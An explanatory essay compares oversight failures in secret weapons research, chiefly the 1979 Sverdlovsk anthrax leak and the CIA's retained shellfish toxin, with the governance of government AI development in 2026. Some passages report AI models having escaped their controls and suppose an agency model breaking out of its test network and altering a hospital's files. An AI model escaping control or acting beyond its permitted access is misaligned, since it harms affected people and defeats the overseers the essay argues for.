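# Oversight failures in state biological and chemical weapons research, and what they imply for governing government AI development

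## State weapons research, its overseers, and government AI in 2026

For most of the twentieth century, several governments secretly researched biological and chemical weapons. Biological weapons harm people, animals or crops with bacteria, viruses or toxins from living things; chemical weapons do so with poisons such as mustard gas and nerve agents. Safety officers, auditors, legislators and, later, international inspectors were responsible for overseeing this work. Defectors, reporters and soldiers who had served as test subjects also ended up acting as overseers, though it wasn't their job. Together they left a long record of how much an overseer can find out about dangerous research that a state wants to hide.

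That record is relevant to government AI development. Government AI here means AI that a defence or intelligence agency builds, trains further, adapts or commissions for its own use, including commercial models altered for classified work. Much of this development is subject to the same kind of secrecy rules that covered the weapons laboratories, and in the United States largely the same bodies are responsible for overseeing it.

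### The weapons programmes

Few states have ever had a serious biological weapons programme. Cross and Carus, in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (2025), count about two dozen countries that have had an organised programme since the start of the twentieth century. Most of these programmes had fewer than 100 staff and produced no effective weapon. Only the United States and the Soviet Union are known to have developed the capacity to release biological agents on a large scale.

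The US biological programme opened its main laboratory in 1943 at Camp Detrick, an Army site in Maryland. US officials feared a German biological arsenal, though poor intelligence reports led the Allies to overestimate it. Cross and Carus think that officials used those reports to justify the programme and that the reports did not really drive it. Scientific advisers, among them the pharmaceutical executive George Merck and the bacteriologist Ira Baldwin, argued for the new weapons. President Richard Nixon ended the offensive programme in November 1969, and the Army destroyed the stocks over the next few years. Defensive research on vaccines and detection continued at the same site, now called Fort Detrick.

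The American chemical programme was older and far bigger by tonnage. The Army founded its Chemical Warfare Service in 1918 and did much of the research at Edgewood Arsenal, also in Maryland. Between 1955 and 1975, Edgewood's researchers tested chemicals on roughly 7,000 soldiers. The United States stopped making chemical weapons in 1990 and finished destroying its declared stockpile in July 2023.

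Britain did its research at Porton Down, a site in Wiltshire that the War Office opened in 1916 in response to German gas attacks. A biological department was added in 1940 under the microbiologist Paul Fildes. Some 20,000 servicemen took part in trials at Porton during the twentieth century. Britain gave up its offensive weapons work in the 1950s, but the government still runs the laboratories for defensive research.

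The Soviet biological weapons programme lasted more than six decades and employed tens of thousands of people. Its most unusual part was Biopreparat, an organisation the government created in the early 1970s. Biopreparat was officially a civilian producer of vaccines and medicines, and it did make some, but its institutes also secretly did weapons research for the military in the years just after the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning it. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

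Foreign governments had mostly missed the Soviet biological weapons program. US intelligence grossly underestimated it even as the Cold War was ending, and Cross and Carus cite a former head of the US National Intelligence Council who called this the worst American intelligence failure of the Cold War. They attribute much of the difficulty to the fact that biological weapons research, unlike a nuclear test, looks almost exactly like civilian biology until somebody trains troops or builds munitions.

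### Secrecy and the people who check

Classification legally restricts information to people with a security clearance, which a government grants after a background check. The United States uses three levels (confidential, secret and top secret), and officials choose between them based on how much damage they expect a leak to do. A compartment further restricts classified information to named people who need it for their work. An auditor with a top-secret clearance therefore can't see every top-secret file, and may not even know that a given project exists.

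Compartmentalising secret research limits what a spy on the staff can reveal, but it also keeps information from a state's own overseers, and perhaps from its leaders. Historians cannot tell whether Mussolini knew of Italy's biological programme when it began, and the German SS pursued offensive biological work against Hitler's explicit orders. Leaders sometimes prefer to keep their distance. Cross and Carus recount that Rhodesia's political leaders were complicit in that country's programme and went to great lengths to avoid being held responsible for it.

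Inspectors general, auditors and regulators do different work. An inspector general is an official inside an agency who audits and investigates it and, under US law, also reports to Congress. This position gives the inspector general access to staff and files, but it also means working in the same agency as the people under investigation, and often under the same political leaders.

An audit is a systematic check of records and practice against a stated rule or standard, and it ends in a report. Inspectors general carry out audits, but the main outside auditor of the U.S. executive branch is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. GAO cannot order an agency to change anything, but its findings can embarrass the agency, and Congress can act on them.

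An independent regulator stands outside the programme and has the power to license, inspect and close it. US laboratories, including military ones, must register with a federal regulator to hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents.

### What the treaties ban

Two treaties now outlaw most of what the old programmes did. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents and toxins of types or in quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification. It also forbids weapons and equipment for delivering them. Because the ban depends on purpose, a state may grow a pathogen to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb, and whether a laboratory is legal can depend on what its directors intend.

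The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, forbids states to develop, make, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and requires its members to destroy their existing stocks and production plants. As in the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the ban depends on purpose, so toxic chemicals may still be used in industry and medicine. Unlike the BWC, the CWC has a standing inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

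### Government AI in 2026

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report to congressional committees, gives this figure and criticises how the department manages the technology. Each "use" is a specific situation in which some part of the department employs AI. Those that GAO examined included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks on its own. The total is self-reported, and it is a poor guide to scale because a single use might serve anything from one office to most of the armed forces.

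The best-known entry is Maven, which began in 2017 as a project to detect and label objects in images and video so that military commands could locate things and point analysts to unusual activity in near real time. The current platform, the Maven Smart System, is made by the data-analysis company Palantir and does much more. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) describes it as the Pentagon's flagship AI software for command and control, battlefield awareness and combining intelligence. Its use across the services surged in 2026 after the department's leaders ordered that it become a formal programme.

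One office is mainly responsible for developing and deploying AI across the department. From 2022 it was the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, successor to a smaller Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Its chief reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense until August 2025, when, according to GAO, the department put the under secretary for research and engineering in charge of the office. On November 13, 2026 it became the Super Intelligence Office. According to the Pentagon's announcement, reproduced in Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), its job is to put these tools in the hands of troops "at speed and scale". The office is therefore both the main promoter of military AI and the main internal supervisor of whether the department uses it responsibly.

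The office changed its name after President Trump signed an order in September 2026 telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their writing. The new name does not mark a technical milestone. Researchers normally reserve the word superintelligence for hypothetical systems that would surpass humans in general ability. The redesign of the office's website was more revealing to outsiders. Vincent found that the site now lists only two officials, and Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who directs the Maven Smart System.

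Less is publicly known about the intelligence agencies. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, has a key role in a voluntary government programme for testing companies' models. The agency's deputy director did not name the companies taking part.

### Using, adapting and training models

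A defence agency can buy a model and use it with little modification, adapt a bought model, or train a frontier model (one among the most capable AI models) in a state project. An overseer would need to see quite different things in each case.

Government use of commercial models is already routine. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a portal for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, with Google's Gemini as its first model. Versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were added in August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The portal handles sensitive but unclassified work such as planning, logistics and paperwork. Using an unmodified commercial product is not government AI development, but the distinction is not always clear, since the Pentagon describes its ChatGPT edition as "tailored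 to warfighter needs".

Commercial models also run on classified networks. In July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a contract worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for the military. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, traces the tools now on the Pentagon's classified networks back to those prototypes, using more than 400 pages of records that the news site The Intercept obtained by suing. In May 2026, the Associated Press reported, in *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* (2026), further agreements covering classified systems. Setty (2026), in *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use*, names Nvidia, Google and SpaceX among the companies. According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* (2026), US forces reportedly used Anthropic's model,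 Claude, in the capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro and in an attack on Iran.

Anthropic then fell out with the Pentagon because it wanted contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes. The department declared the company a supply-chain risk and ordered its models out of national security systems. A federal judge ruled against the Pentagon in August 2026, with a second case still before another court, but by then the department was well into replacing the models. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Maven had switched months earlier and that Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, put the whole move at about 90% complete on September 10. A supplier's conditions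 can restrain a government, but probably not for long once other suppliers are willing to sell without them.

Adapting a model for military use involves more than installing it on a secure network. Commercial models decline some requests because their makers train them to, and a military customer may want fewer refusals. In a contract document from The Intercept's lawsuit, the Pentagon sought a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". Both OpenAI and the Pentagon called the document a draft, and OpenAI said that it had rejected the wording and that the final contract does not contain it. But Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the lawsuit had sought only executed contracts, and that a government lawyer confirmed the document as the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The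 Pentagon evidently asked for the clause, but whether it ever bound anyone remains in dispute.

In early 2026, the models on classified networks could process classified documents but were not trained on them. The Decoder (2026), relaying an article in *MIT Technology Review*, described Pentagon plans for secure sites where companies would train military versions on classified data. The department would keep ownership of the data, company staff would need clearances, and trials would start with unclassified material. Any researcher can test the public version of a commercial model, and some of the findings will hold for a lightly modified copy. A version with its refusals reduced, or one trained on years of surveillance reports, may behave differently, and only people with clearances could test it.

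Training a frontier model in a state project is, so far, only a proposal. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made it the leading recommendation of its 2024 annual report. The commission's *2024 Executive Summary* (2024) calls on Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. Congress would give the executive branch multiyear authority to sign contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the project would get top priority for supplies under defence procurement rules. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the work would have to run through contracts with AI companies, and noted that the original Manhattan Project had also relied on industry. The proposal therefore does not require a government laboratory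 staffed by government scientists.

Secrecy was one of the first objections. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Matt Chessen, a former diplomat, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, argued for a public, civilian-led effort modelled on the Apollo moon programme. They thought a secret, centralised project would concentrate power in a few hands and feed public suspicion of AI, and might provoke a militarised race with China that the United States ought to avoid.

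Nothing public up to December 2026 points to an American project of the kind the commission wanted. The closest is the Genesis Mission, a civilian project launched by presidential order in November 2025, which links the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories to speed up science with AI. In August 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced a family of models under the mission, with open weights that anyone may download and run. According to Arcee's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026), Arcee, a private company, has secured the computing power for the first model and will train it, rather than the government. None of this rules out a classified project, in the United States or elsewhere. Biopreparat employed thousands of people and still went largely unrecognised abroad for well over a decade.

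### The four questions

The same four questions apply to any overseer, from a laboratory's own safety officer to an international inspectorate. Did the overseer learn of the activity? Could it check the facts for itself? Could it stop or change the activity? Was it safe from removal or pressure by those it watched?

Suppose an intelligence agency retrains a commercial model to search intercepted messages for people who deserve closer surveillance. The project is compartmented, so only people on an access list may know about it. The agency's inspector general has a top-secret clearance but is not on the list. She never hears of the project, so she cannot review it, however skilled and honest she is.

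Suppose the overseer does learn of the project and gets on the access list. The project office tells her in a summary that the model passed its tests. Unless she can get the raw results and bring in someone who can rerun the model, she can only repeat the office's account under her own name. Suppose she does both and finds that the model flags innocent people far more often than the office reported. If she can only make recommendations, the director can still put the model into service. And if she loses her post after taking the matter to Congress, her successor will know to avoid similar projects.

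Few overseers could answer yes to all four questions, but oversight can sometimes still work because one overseer can supply what another lacks. A newspaper cannot close a laboratory, for example, but a legislature that reads its reporting may be able to. The exception is the question about learning of the activity, because somebody outside the programme has to know it exists before anyone can check it, stop it or come under pressure for trying.

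## How secrecy hid accidents: the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak

The largest documented outbreak of inhaled anthrax began in April 1979 in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a Soviet city of 1.2 million people. Anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat until the Soviet Union dissolved.

Anthrax is a bacterial disease, mostly of sheep and cattle, that does not spread from person to person. People can catch it through a cut in the skin, by eating infected meat, or by breathing in the spores, which is rare and especially deadly. How the victims caught it mattered a great deal politically, because infected meat would have meant a failure of food inspection, while inhaled spores in the middle of a city pointed to the military.

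### The leak and the official story

The laboratory was in Compound 19, a closed military site in the south of the city. The cause of the leak is still a little uncertain. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), a collection of declassified documents, reports that people involved in the Soviet programme later said maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter in an exhaust vent. *The Political Determinants of Delayed Diagnosis* (Guillemin, 2002) treats the missing filter as one likely theory and an outdated filtration system as another. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) adds that workers had already complained about clogged filters and neglected maintenance. It also reports that senior officers learned of the accident, but that nobody told city officials or even the defence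 ministry in Moscow.

The spores escaped on April 2, and the first victims fell ill two days later. Veterinarians south of the city soon confirmed anthrax in dead livestock, but the hospital doctors apparently did not hear about it. On April 7 and 8 the doctors noticed that seemingly healthy workers from one district were suddenly dying. They feared a contagious disease. Some hospital staff refused to come to work, and a few stayed at the hospital to avoid infecting their families. On April 10 the pathologist Faina Abramova recognised the signs of anthrax during an autopsy, and a laboratory confirmed it the next day, by which time 21 people had died.

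The city's health service then acted quickly, but on the wrong information. Posters and newspapers warned people about uninspected meat, and inspectors at highway checkpoints confiscated and burned it. Police shot stray dogs. Volunteers delivered antibiotics only to patients' households, although thousands of other people had been in the path of the spores. Seventeen people died without reaching a hospital, even though the campaign was under way. Guillemin thinks they probably dismissed their early symptoms, which resemble flu. People who had not eaten suspicious meat had little reason to worry about a fever.

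The KGB, the Soviet security service, confiscated the hospital records. *How the Russians poisoned their own* (Connor, 1993) reports that Abramova and her colleague Lev Grinberg nevertheless kept tissue samples preserved in paraffin and their notes on 42 autopsies. Grinberg later said that he had shown the samples to nobody and had never been in contact with the security service about them.

### What outsiders believed

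A Russian émigré publication in Frankfurt printed the first brief report of the accident in October 1979. Early in 1980 it reported an explosion at a secret military site and about a thousand deaths. American analysts then re-examined satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring and, as Wampler and Blanton recount, found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and a visit to the city by the Soviet defence minister. The United States had collected this evidence months earlier, but nobody had known to look for it.

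In March 1980 the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* attributed the outbreak to an accident at the military site and found a "high probability" that the Soviets still had an active weapons programme there. The State Department agreed that weapons stocks were involved, but did not think the evidence proved current production. When the US embassy asked for an explanation that month, Moscow replied within days that people had eaten infected meat from the black market.

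The Americans correctly identified the source but were wrong about much else. They suspected an explosion, and a 1986 Defense Intelligence Agency pamphlet repeated reports of 1,000 or more cases. They also believed that inhaled anthrax killed within days. Because people kept dying for weeks, they accepted part of the Soviet story and supposed that the later victims had eaten meat from contaminated cattle.

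Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, reviewed the intelligence reports at the CIA's request and, given these weak points, doubted the whole accusation. Most of the reports were second-hand, and an American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. The same agencies were accusing Soviet allies of spraying a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a charge that Meselson and others investigated and found unsubstantiated.

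Meselson discussed the outbreak with Soviet doctors in Moscow in 1986. In April 1988 he arranged for some of them, who had worked on the outbreak, to present their account in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts. They described 96 cases and 64 deaths, and attributed every death to infected meat. Meselson called this explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what doctors knew about anthrax, and told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported it. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) wrote that they had found the case plausible but in need of further evidence. But Connor quotes Meselson writing in 1988 that there was "no evidence of inhalatory anthrax".

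The Soviet figures themselves showed some of the problems with the Soviet account. In a secret memo to the CIA's deputy director, *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak*, Einsel (1988) pointed out that two-thirds of the victims were male, nearly all were adults, and no household had more than one case. Families share meals, so this looked more like an accident near a workplace than contaminated food. But Einsel wrote that the US government could say little in public beyond the 1986 pamphlet, and described the Soviet version as "plausible to persons without access to intelligence". American secrecy about sources thus helped a false Soviet story survive among American scientists.

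Russians themselves eventually discredited the official story. Russian newspapers began questioning it in 1990, and in February 1992 President Boris Yeltsin told President George Bush that the accident had happened at a biological weapons site. He said so publicly in May. Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, and his account shows how little a powerful local official could find out. He said that he had gone to Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, and that Andropov phoned the defence minister and ordered the production facilities scrapped. Yeltsin believed this had been done, but later learned that the laboratories had moved to another region and continued their work. Some officers never accepted his admission. In 1998 a Russian general told an interviewer that he had compared three explanations by computer, and that sabotage meant to discredit the institute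 had scored highest.

### How the field study found the source

Yeltsin's statement alone was inconclusive, because he gave no details and the chairman of his own disarmament committee doubted him. Meselson and a team of American and Russian researchers provided the proof through their work in the city in June 1992 and August 1993.

With the hospital records gone, the investigators first had to work out who had died. They obtained a list of 68 names that the government had compiled from KGB records to compensate families, and compared it with gravestones, surviving hospital lists and Abramova and Grinberg's autopsy notes. They also interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of the dead. They removed three people whose preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax and added one unidentified man, for a total of 66 deaths. They also identified 11 survivors.

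In 1993 Abramova, Grinberg and two colleagues published evidence from the tissue samples that the victims had breathed in the spores. The Soviet doctors had pointed to damage in the intestines, but the bacteria had spread there from the lungs through the blood.

The team still had to find out where the spores had come from. The victims' home addresses formed only a loose pattern, because about a third of the victims had lived outside the affected district. Guillemin, who led the interviews, therefore asked families where each person had been during the day in early April. The team knew both the home and the workplace of 66 patients, including survivors. When the researchers mapped these patients by daytime location, 57 fell in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three of the other nine lived in the strip.

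Five men who neither lived nor worked in that part of the city made it possible to date the leak. They had attended military reserve classes at Compound 32, an army base next door to Compound 19. The classes began at 8:30 a.m. on Monday, April 2, and a diary confirmed that date. The men went home every evening, so they must have breathed in the spores during the daytime that week.

The team then checked the wind readings that the city's airport had taken every three hours. An American research centre in Colorado held copies of the data. April 2 was the only day between the start of the reserve classes and the first illnesses when the wind blew along the strip, and it did so from before dawn until evening. In the rest of April, fewer than 2% of the readings showed wind from that direction.

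Livestock had also died of anthrax in six villages along an extension of the same line. The farthest, Abramovo, was about 50 km from the laboratory. A report by veterinarians and local officials dated the first deaths there, of two sheep, to April 5. The owners of six dead sheep confirmed the losses and said that no people in the village had fallen ill.

An airborne leak explains why the victims' workplaces and the six villages lay on one line, which started at a military laboratory and matched the wind on the only day consistent with the reservists' movements. If the meat story were true, this pattern would be a coincidence. An outbreak in livestock was still believable, because anthrax was common in the region.

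The study's map of the victims could not show what the laboratory had been working on, or whether the Soviet Union had broken the Biological Weapons Convention. Meselson's team estimated that less than a gram of spores had escaped, an amount that could have come from permitted defensive research. American weapons experts thought the true amount was far higher, which suggested weapons production, and Ken Alibek, a senior Soviet defector, supported them.

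### What the silence cost

Guillemin argues that secrecy caused some of the deaths directly, because it kept doctors from knowing what they were treating and the public from knowing who was at risk. The officers may not have understood at first that they had caused a disaster. But by April 9, veterinarians had confirmed the animal cases and a Compound 19 employee had died. At least 45 of the 66 people who would die were still alive. With a truthful warning, everyone who had been downwind would have known to see a doctor at the first sign of illness, and the health service could have given them all antibiotics.

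Disclosing the leak would not have saved everyone. When someone mailed anthrax to American offices in 2001, doctors initially misdiagnosed all but one of the 11 cases of inhaled anthrax. Six of the patients were postal workers from buildings that had handled the letters, which the media had already reported, and two of the six died. Information helps only if doctors connect it to their patients, and the doctors at Sverdlovsk had no chance to do so because the leak was kept secret.

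The silence also kept a medical discovery from the rest of the world. Doctors had thought that inhaled anthrax developed within about a week, but one Sverdlovsk victim fell ill 43 days after the leak. Soviet doctors were not free to publish the true date and cause of the outbreak in 1979, so outsiders could not be sure of this until the 1992 investigation. Because of this finding, American doctors prescribed up to three months of antibiotics to people exposed in the 2001 anthrax attacks. The Soviet Union responded to the leak mainly by moving production from the laboratory to Stepnogorsk, a remote city in Kazakhstan.

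The Soviet government had already hidden a smallpox outbreak in Kazakhstan. In 1971 the disease infected ten people in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea, and killed three. Moscow did not report the outbreak to the World Health Organization, which was then trying to eradicate smallpox, and few people abroad knew of it until American researchers published a Soviet medical report in 2002. The first patient was a young scientist on a research ship that had sailed near Vozrozhdeniya Island, where the Soviet military tested biological weapons. Alan Zelicoff, an American physician, concluded that a weapons test had infected her. Pyotr Burgasov, the deputy health minister who later led the public health response at Sverdlovsk, also blamed a test in a 2001 interview with a Russian newspaper. The original Soviet investigators thought she had caught the virus on shore, although she denied leaving the ship.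 A natural source is possible, since smallpox was spreading from Afghanistan into neighbouring countries at the time. The cause is still disputed and, after thirty years of secrecy, may never be settled.

Other governments and some companies have kept quiet with similar results. Iraq did not report a smallpox outbreak in 1972. A pilgrim who caught the disease in Baghdad took it home to Yugoslavia, where it infected 175 people and killed 35. Dhawan and colleagues describe a 1950s report in the United States that linked a company's polio vaccine to 37 cases of polio and was kept confidential even from public health authorities. They reviewed seven well-known outbreaks that they attribute to laboratories or vaccine makers, and repeatedly found late official communication and misinformation. The review cannot show how often accidents lead to cover-ups, because they chose outbreaks that researchers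 had already studied closely and because any sample would miss the best-hidden accidents.

### What Washington withheld in 2026

In 2026 the US government withheld some of the basic information outsiders would need to notice an AI accident like Sverdlovsk at an American defence agency. Nobody has shown that any such agency is hiding one.

The Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office used to publish its senior posts and their holders. Since the redesign in November, its website lists only the head, Cameron Stanley, and the principal deputy, Andy Mapes. Vincent asked the Pentagon for the current structure but did not get it. An anonymous source told her that Army Colonel Molly Solsbury no longer ran the Maven Smart System and that several other senior jobs were empty. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, said that reorganising is normal but that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail".

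This loss is fairly small and may be temporary. Hiding officials' names could make it harder for foreign spies to target them, and congressional committees can presumably still ask for the names. But the office had published the names for years, apparently without considering that too dangerous. A reporter or outside researcher who hears that Maven has failed will now find it harder to learn who is responsible for it.

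The second case is more serious. In August 2026 the White House finished a voluntary framework under which the government reviews frontier models before companies release them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not published the text. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), written for the campaign group Protect Democracy, criticizes the administration for not disclosing which companies took part or what legal authority the framework rested on. The group sued under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets people request government records.

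The government soon released 132 pages, but according to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, they revealed the framework only "very partly". The two sides then agreed on which records the government would look for. But in early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had declined to produce the key documents. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), officials had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page. The framework itself is only seven pages long. Officials cited three exemptions, for classified information, material that other laws keep secret, and privileged discussions inside the government.

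The framework covers commercial models before release, and does not obviously cover the versions agencies adapt for themselves. But those versions start out as commercial models, and DiMolfetta found that the National Security Agency has a key role in the testing. If its testers discovered that a popular model could be tricked into leaking its users' files, outsiders without the framework's text could not tell whether it requires the testers to warn the company or allows the agency to keep the flaw secret and use it to spy. The White House was also working with companies on secret safety measures after AI models had escaped their controls. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers criticised its approach as "ad-hoc".

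### Which facts about an accident can be shared

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. Anyone who steals a copy of a model's weights, the numbers set during training, can run the model. An adversary that learns what a military model is built to detect can hide from it, and one that learns where the model fails can cause the failure on purpose. A published flaw stays dangerous until somebody fixes it. Testers also need to keep some tests private, because a company that knows the questions can train its model to answer them.

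Guillemin accepts that weapons development involves secrecy, and asks how much is needed and for what ends. She also calls it "completely unrealistic" to imagine the officers of Compound 19 speaking up in 1979. The Soviet programme was illegal, so admitting the leak would have exposed a treaty violation. A lawful AI programme is in a much better position to admit an accident, because doing so would not reveal that the programme itself was illegal.

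The doctors in Sverdlovsk needed to know that anthrax had escaped into the air, when, and over which part of the city, but not how the laboratory had made it or what the military planned to do with it. Information about AI accidents can often be divided in the same way. Suppose an intelligence agency's adapted model gets out of its test network and changes files on a hospital's computers. The hospital needs to know right away when this happened, which machines the model reached and how to repair the damage. The company that made the original model needs to know what kind of failure it was, since its other customers may be at risk. The public can hear that an accident happened and whether the system is still running. None of them needs the model's weights, the agency's secret data or the exact instructions that triggered the accident.

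Some facts are harder to separate. If a targeting model mistakes a certain kind of civilian truck for a missile launcher, publishing the error could save drivers' lives, but could also teach an enemy how to make the model waste missiles. Software security researchers have a partial answer, which is usually to tell the maker about a flaw first and publish it after a repair or a fixed deadline. Without the deadline, a delay for security reasons can quietly become permanent. This approach will not solve every case. An agency whose model wrongly selects people for surveillance cannot easily warn them without revealing the surveillance, so an overseer with a security clearance would have to act on their behalf.

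Preserving evidence of an accident is a precaution that reveals no secrets. Investigators could reconstruct the Sverdlovsk leak because graves, tissue samples and weather records had survived outside the military's control. An AI accident on a classified network may leave only computer logs, and the agency that had the accident may hold the only copies. If the agency deletes them, investigators who arrive thirteen years later, as they did at Sverdlovsk, will have no evidence to work from.

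## Orders and safety checks left to the agency itself

Most oversight of secret research happens inside the agency that does the research. A president or director gives an order, and the staff carry it out and report that they have done so. The agency usually also writes its own safety procedures and tests its own products. Insiders are well placed to do this because they have the clearances, know the work, and can act the same day. But internal oversight failed in two well-documented American cases. CIA scientists kept a poison that President Nixon had ordered destroyed, and an Army laboratory in Utah sent out live anthrax for about a decade, believing it was dead. Unlike the Soviet leadership after Sverdlovsk, senior officials in Washington had nothing to cover up, because they apparently did not know about either failure.

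### The poison the CIA kept

When Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, he left the status of toxins unclear. A toxin is a poison made by a living thing, but it is itself a chemical, so officials could argue about whether it was a biological or a chemical weapon. On February 14, 1970, Nixon settled the question by committing the United States to destroy its toxin weapons and all its stocks of toxins except those needed for defensive research. The public announcement said the policy covered toxins whether they were produced biologically or by chemical synthesis. Six days later, a secret memorandum informed the heads of the agencies concerned, including CIA director Richard Helms, of the decision.

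The CIA had its own stock of biological agents at Fort Detrick. Under a 1952 agreement, the Army's Special Operations Division there developed and stored the agents for the CIA in a project code-named MKNAOMI. Only two or three CIA officers had access to the project at any time. The main source on what happened to the stock is the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1976), the published hearings of a Senate committee that investigated the intelligence agencies.

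The CIA's first written response to Nixon's order included a way around it. In February 1970 Nathan Gordon, a chemist who ran the CIA's chemistry branch, drafted a memorandum to Helms in the name of Thomas Karamessines, the deputy director in charge of covert operations. Gordon cited the president's orders, noted that the CIA's stock was not on Fort Detrick's inventory, and listed its contents, including a shellfish toxin. He wrote that if Helms wanted to keep this "special capability", a private research company in Baltimore could store the stock for no more than $75,000 a year. Gordon's superior Sidney Gottlieb, who headed the Technical Services Division, decided not to send the draft. Helms and Karamessines testified that they had never seen it, and the CIA found only an unsigned carbon copy.

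Gottlieb chose to end the project instead. Gordon went to Fort Detrick and told the Army to do whatever it liked with the CIA's stock. Some days later, by Gordon's account, an Army project officer phoned to ask whether the CIA wanted its shellfish toxin back before the Army destroyed everything. Gordon discussed it with his project officer and a technical consultant, and they said yes. They put the containers in a freezer in a locked CIA storeroom in Washington and told none of their superiors. William Colby, director of the CIA by 1975, said instead that the toxin was already in Washington when Gordon passed on the instruction to destroy the stock, and that Gordon left it out. There was very little written evidence to show which account was right.

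Gordon thought he was getting 5 grams of shellfish toxin but received about 11. Senator Frank Church, the committee's chairman, said this was around a third of all the shellfish toxin ever produced, and a CIA official had told the committee that it was enough to kill at least 14,000 people. The extra 6 grams or so probably belonged to the Army unit, but Colby admitted that the CIA did not know where they had come from. The labels on the two cans gave the quantities, and one listed the US Public Health Service as the source. Gordon said he did not remember seeing the labels.

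### Why nobody checked

Gordon told the senators that he and his colleagues had considered shellfish toxin a chemical, so an order about biological weapons did not cover it. He also said the order was meant for the Defense Department, which the CIA was not part of. Senator Walter Mondale read him the passage about chemical synthesis and complained that he switched defences whenever the committee pressed him on one. Helms answered "Certainly" when asked whether the order applied to the CIA. Gordon's own draft also counts against him, because it had named the toxin among the materials that the president's order put at risk.

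Gordon had a stronger defense regarding how the presidential order reached him. He learned of it from the *Washington Post* and then asked for a copy of the press release. The memorandum addressed to the CIA was classified secret, which kept it from Gordon, who had the key to the storeroom. Helms doubted that it would have gone further than Karamessines. Gordon testified that he would probably have decided differently if he had seen the memorandum.

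Karamessines testified that he had orally ordered Gottlieb to end the CIA's programme and return anything in the agency's own custody to Fort Detrick for destruction. Gordon testified that he never received this instruction and would have searched the storeroom if he had. Gottlieb reported that he had carried out the order, and Karamessines considered the matter closed. Helms trusted both men completely and said that a conversation with them was "as good as writing it in letters of blood". He also thought that a secret organisation could not function if it had to put everything in writing. When Church asked who had told him that the toxins were gone, Helms said that he had read about it in the newspapers, among other things.

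Checking would have been easy, since the storeroom measured about 8 feet by 10. But Gordon kept no log of what came in and never took an inventory, and he did not know that the room held a little shellfish toxin before the delivery from Fort Detrick. When Church asked Colby whether anyone had made a count or confirmed the destruction, Colby replied, "Apparently not, sir."

The Army's procedures for its own stock, by contrast, were so elaborate that staff destroyed the same materials several times, partly to convince the public and other countries, according to Senator Charles Mathias. These procedures would not have revealed the missing toxin, because the CIA's stock was not on the Army's list. A thorough check of declared holdings can make a programme look closed even when an undeclared holding remains elsewhere.

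Even the White House may not have known what it was ordering the CIA to give up. Helms had not told the National Security Council group that studied the question before Nixon's decision what the CIA held. He said that by custom such groups did not hear about secret activities unless someone specifically asked for a briefing. He did not recall telling Nixon or the national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, either, though he thought Nixon might have known from his years as vice president.

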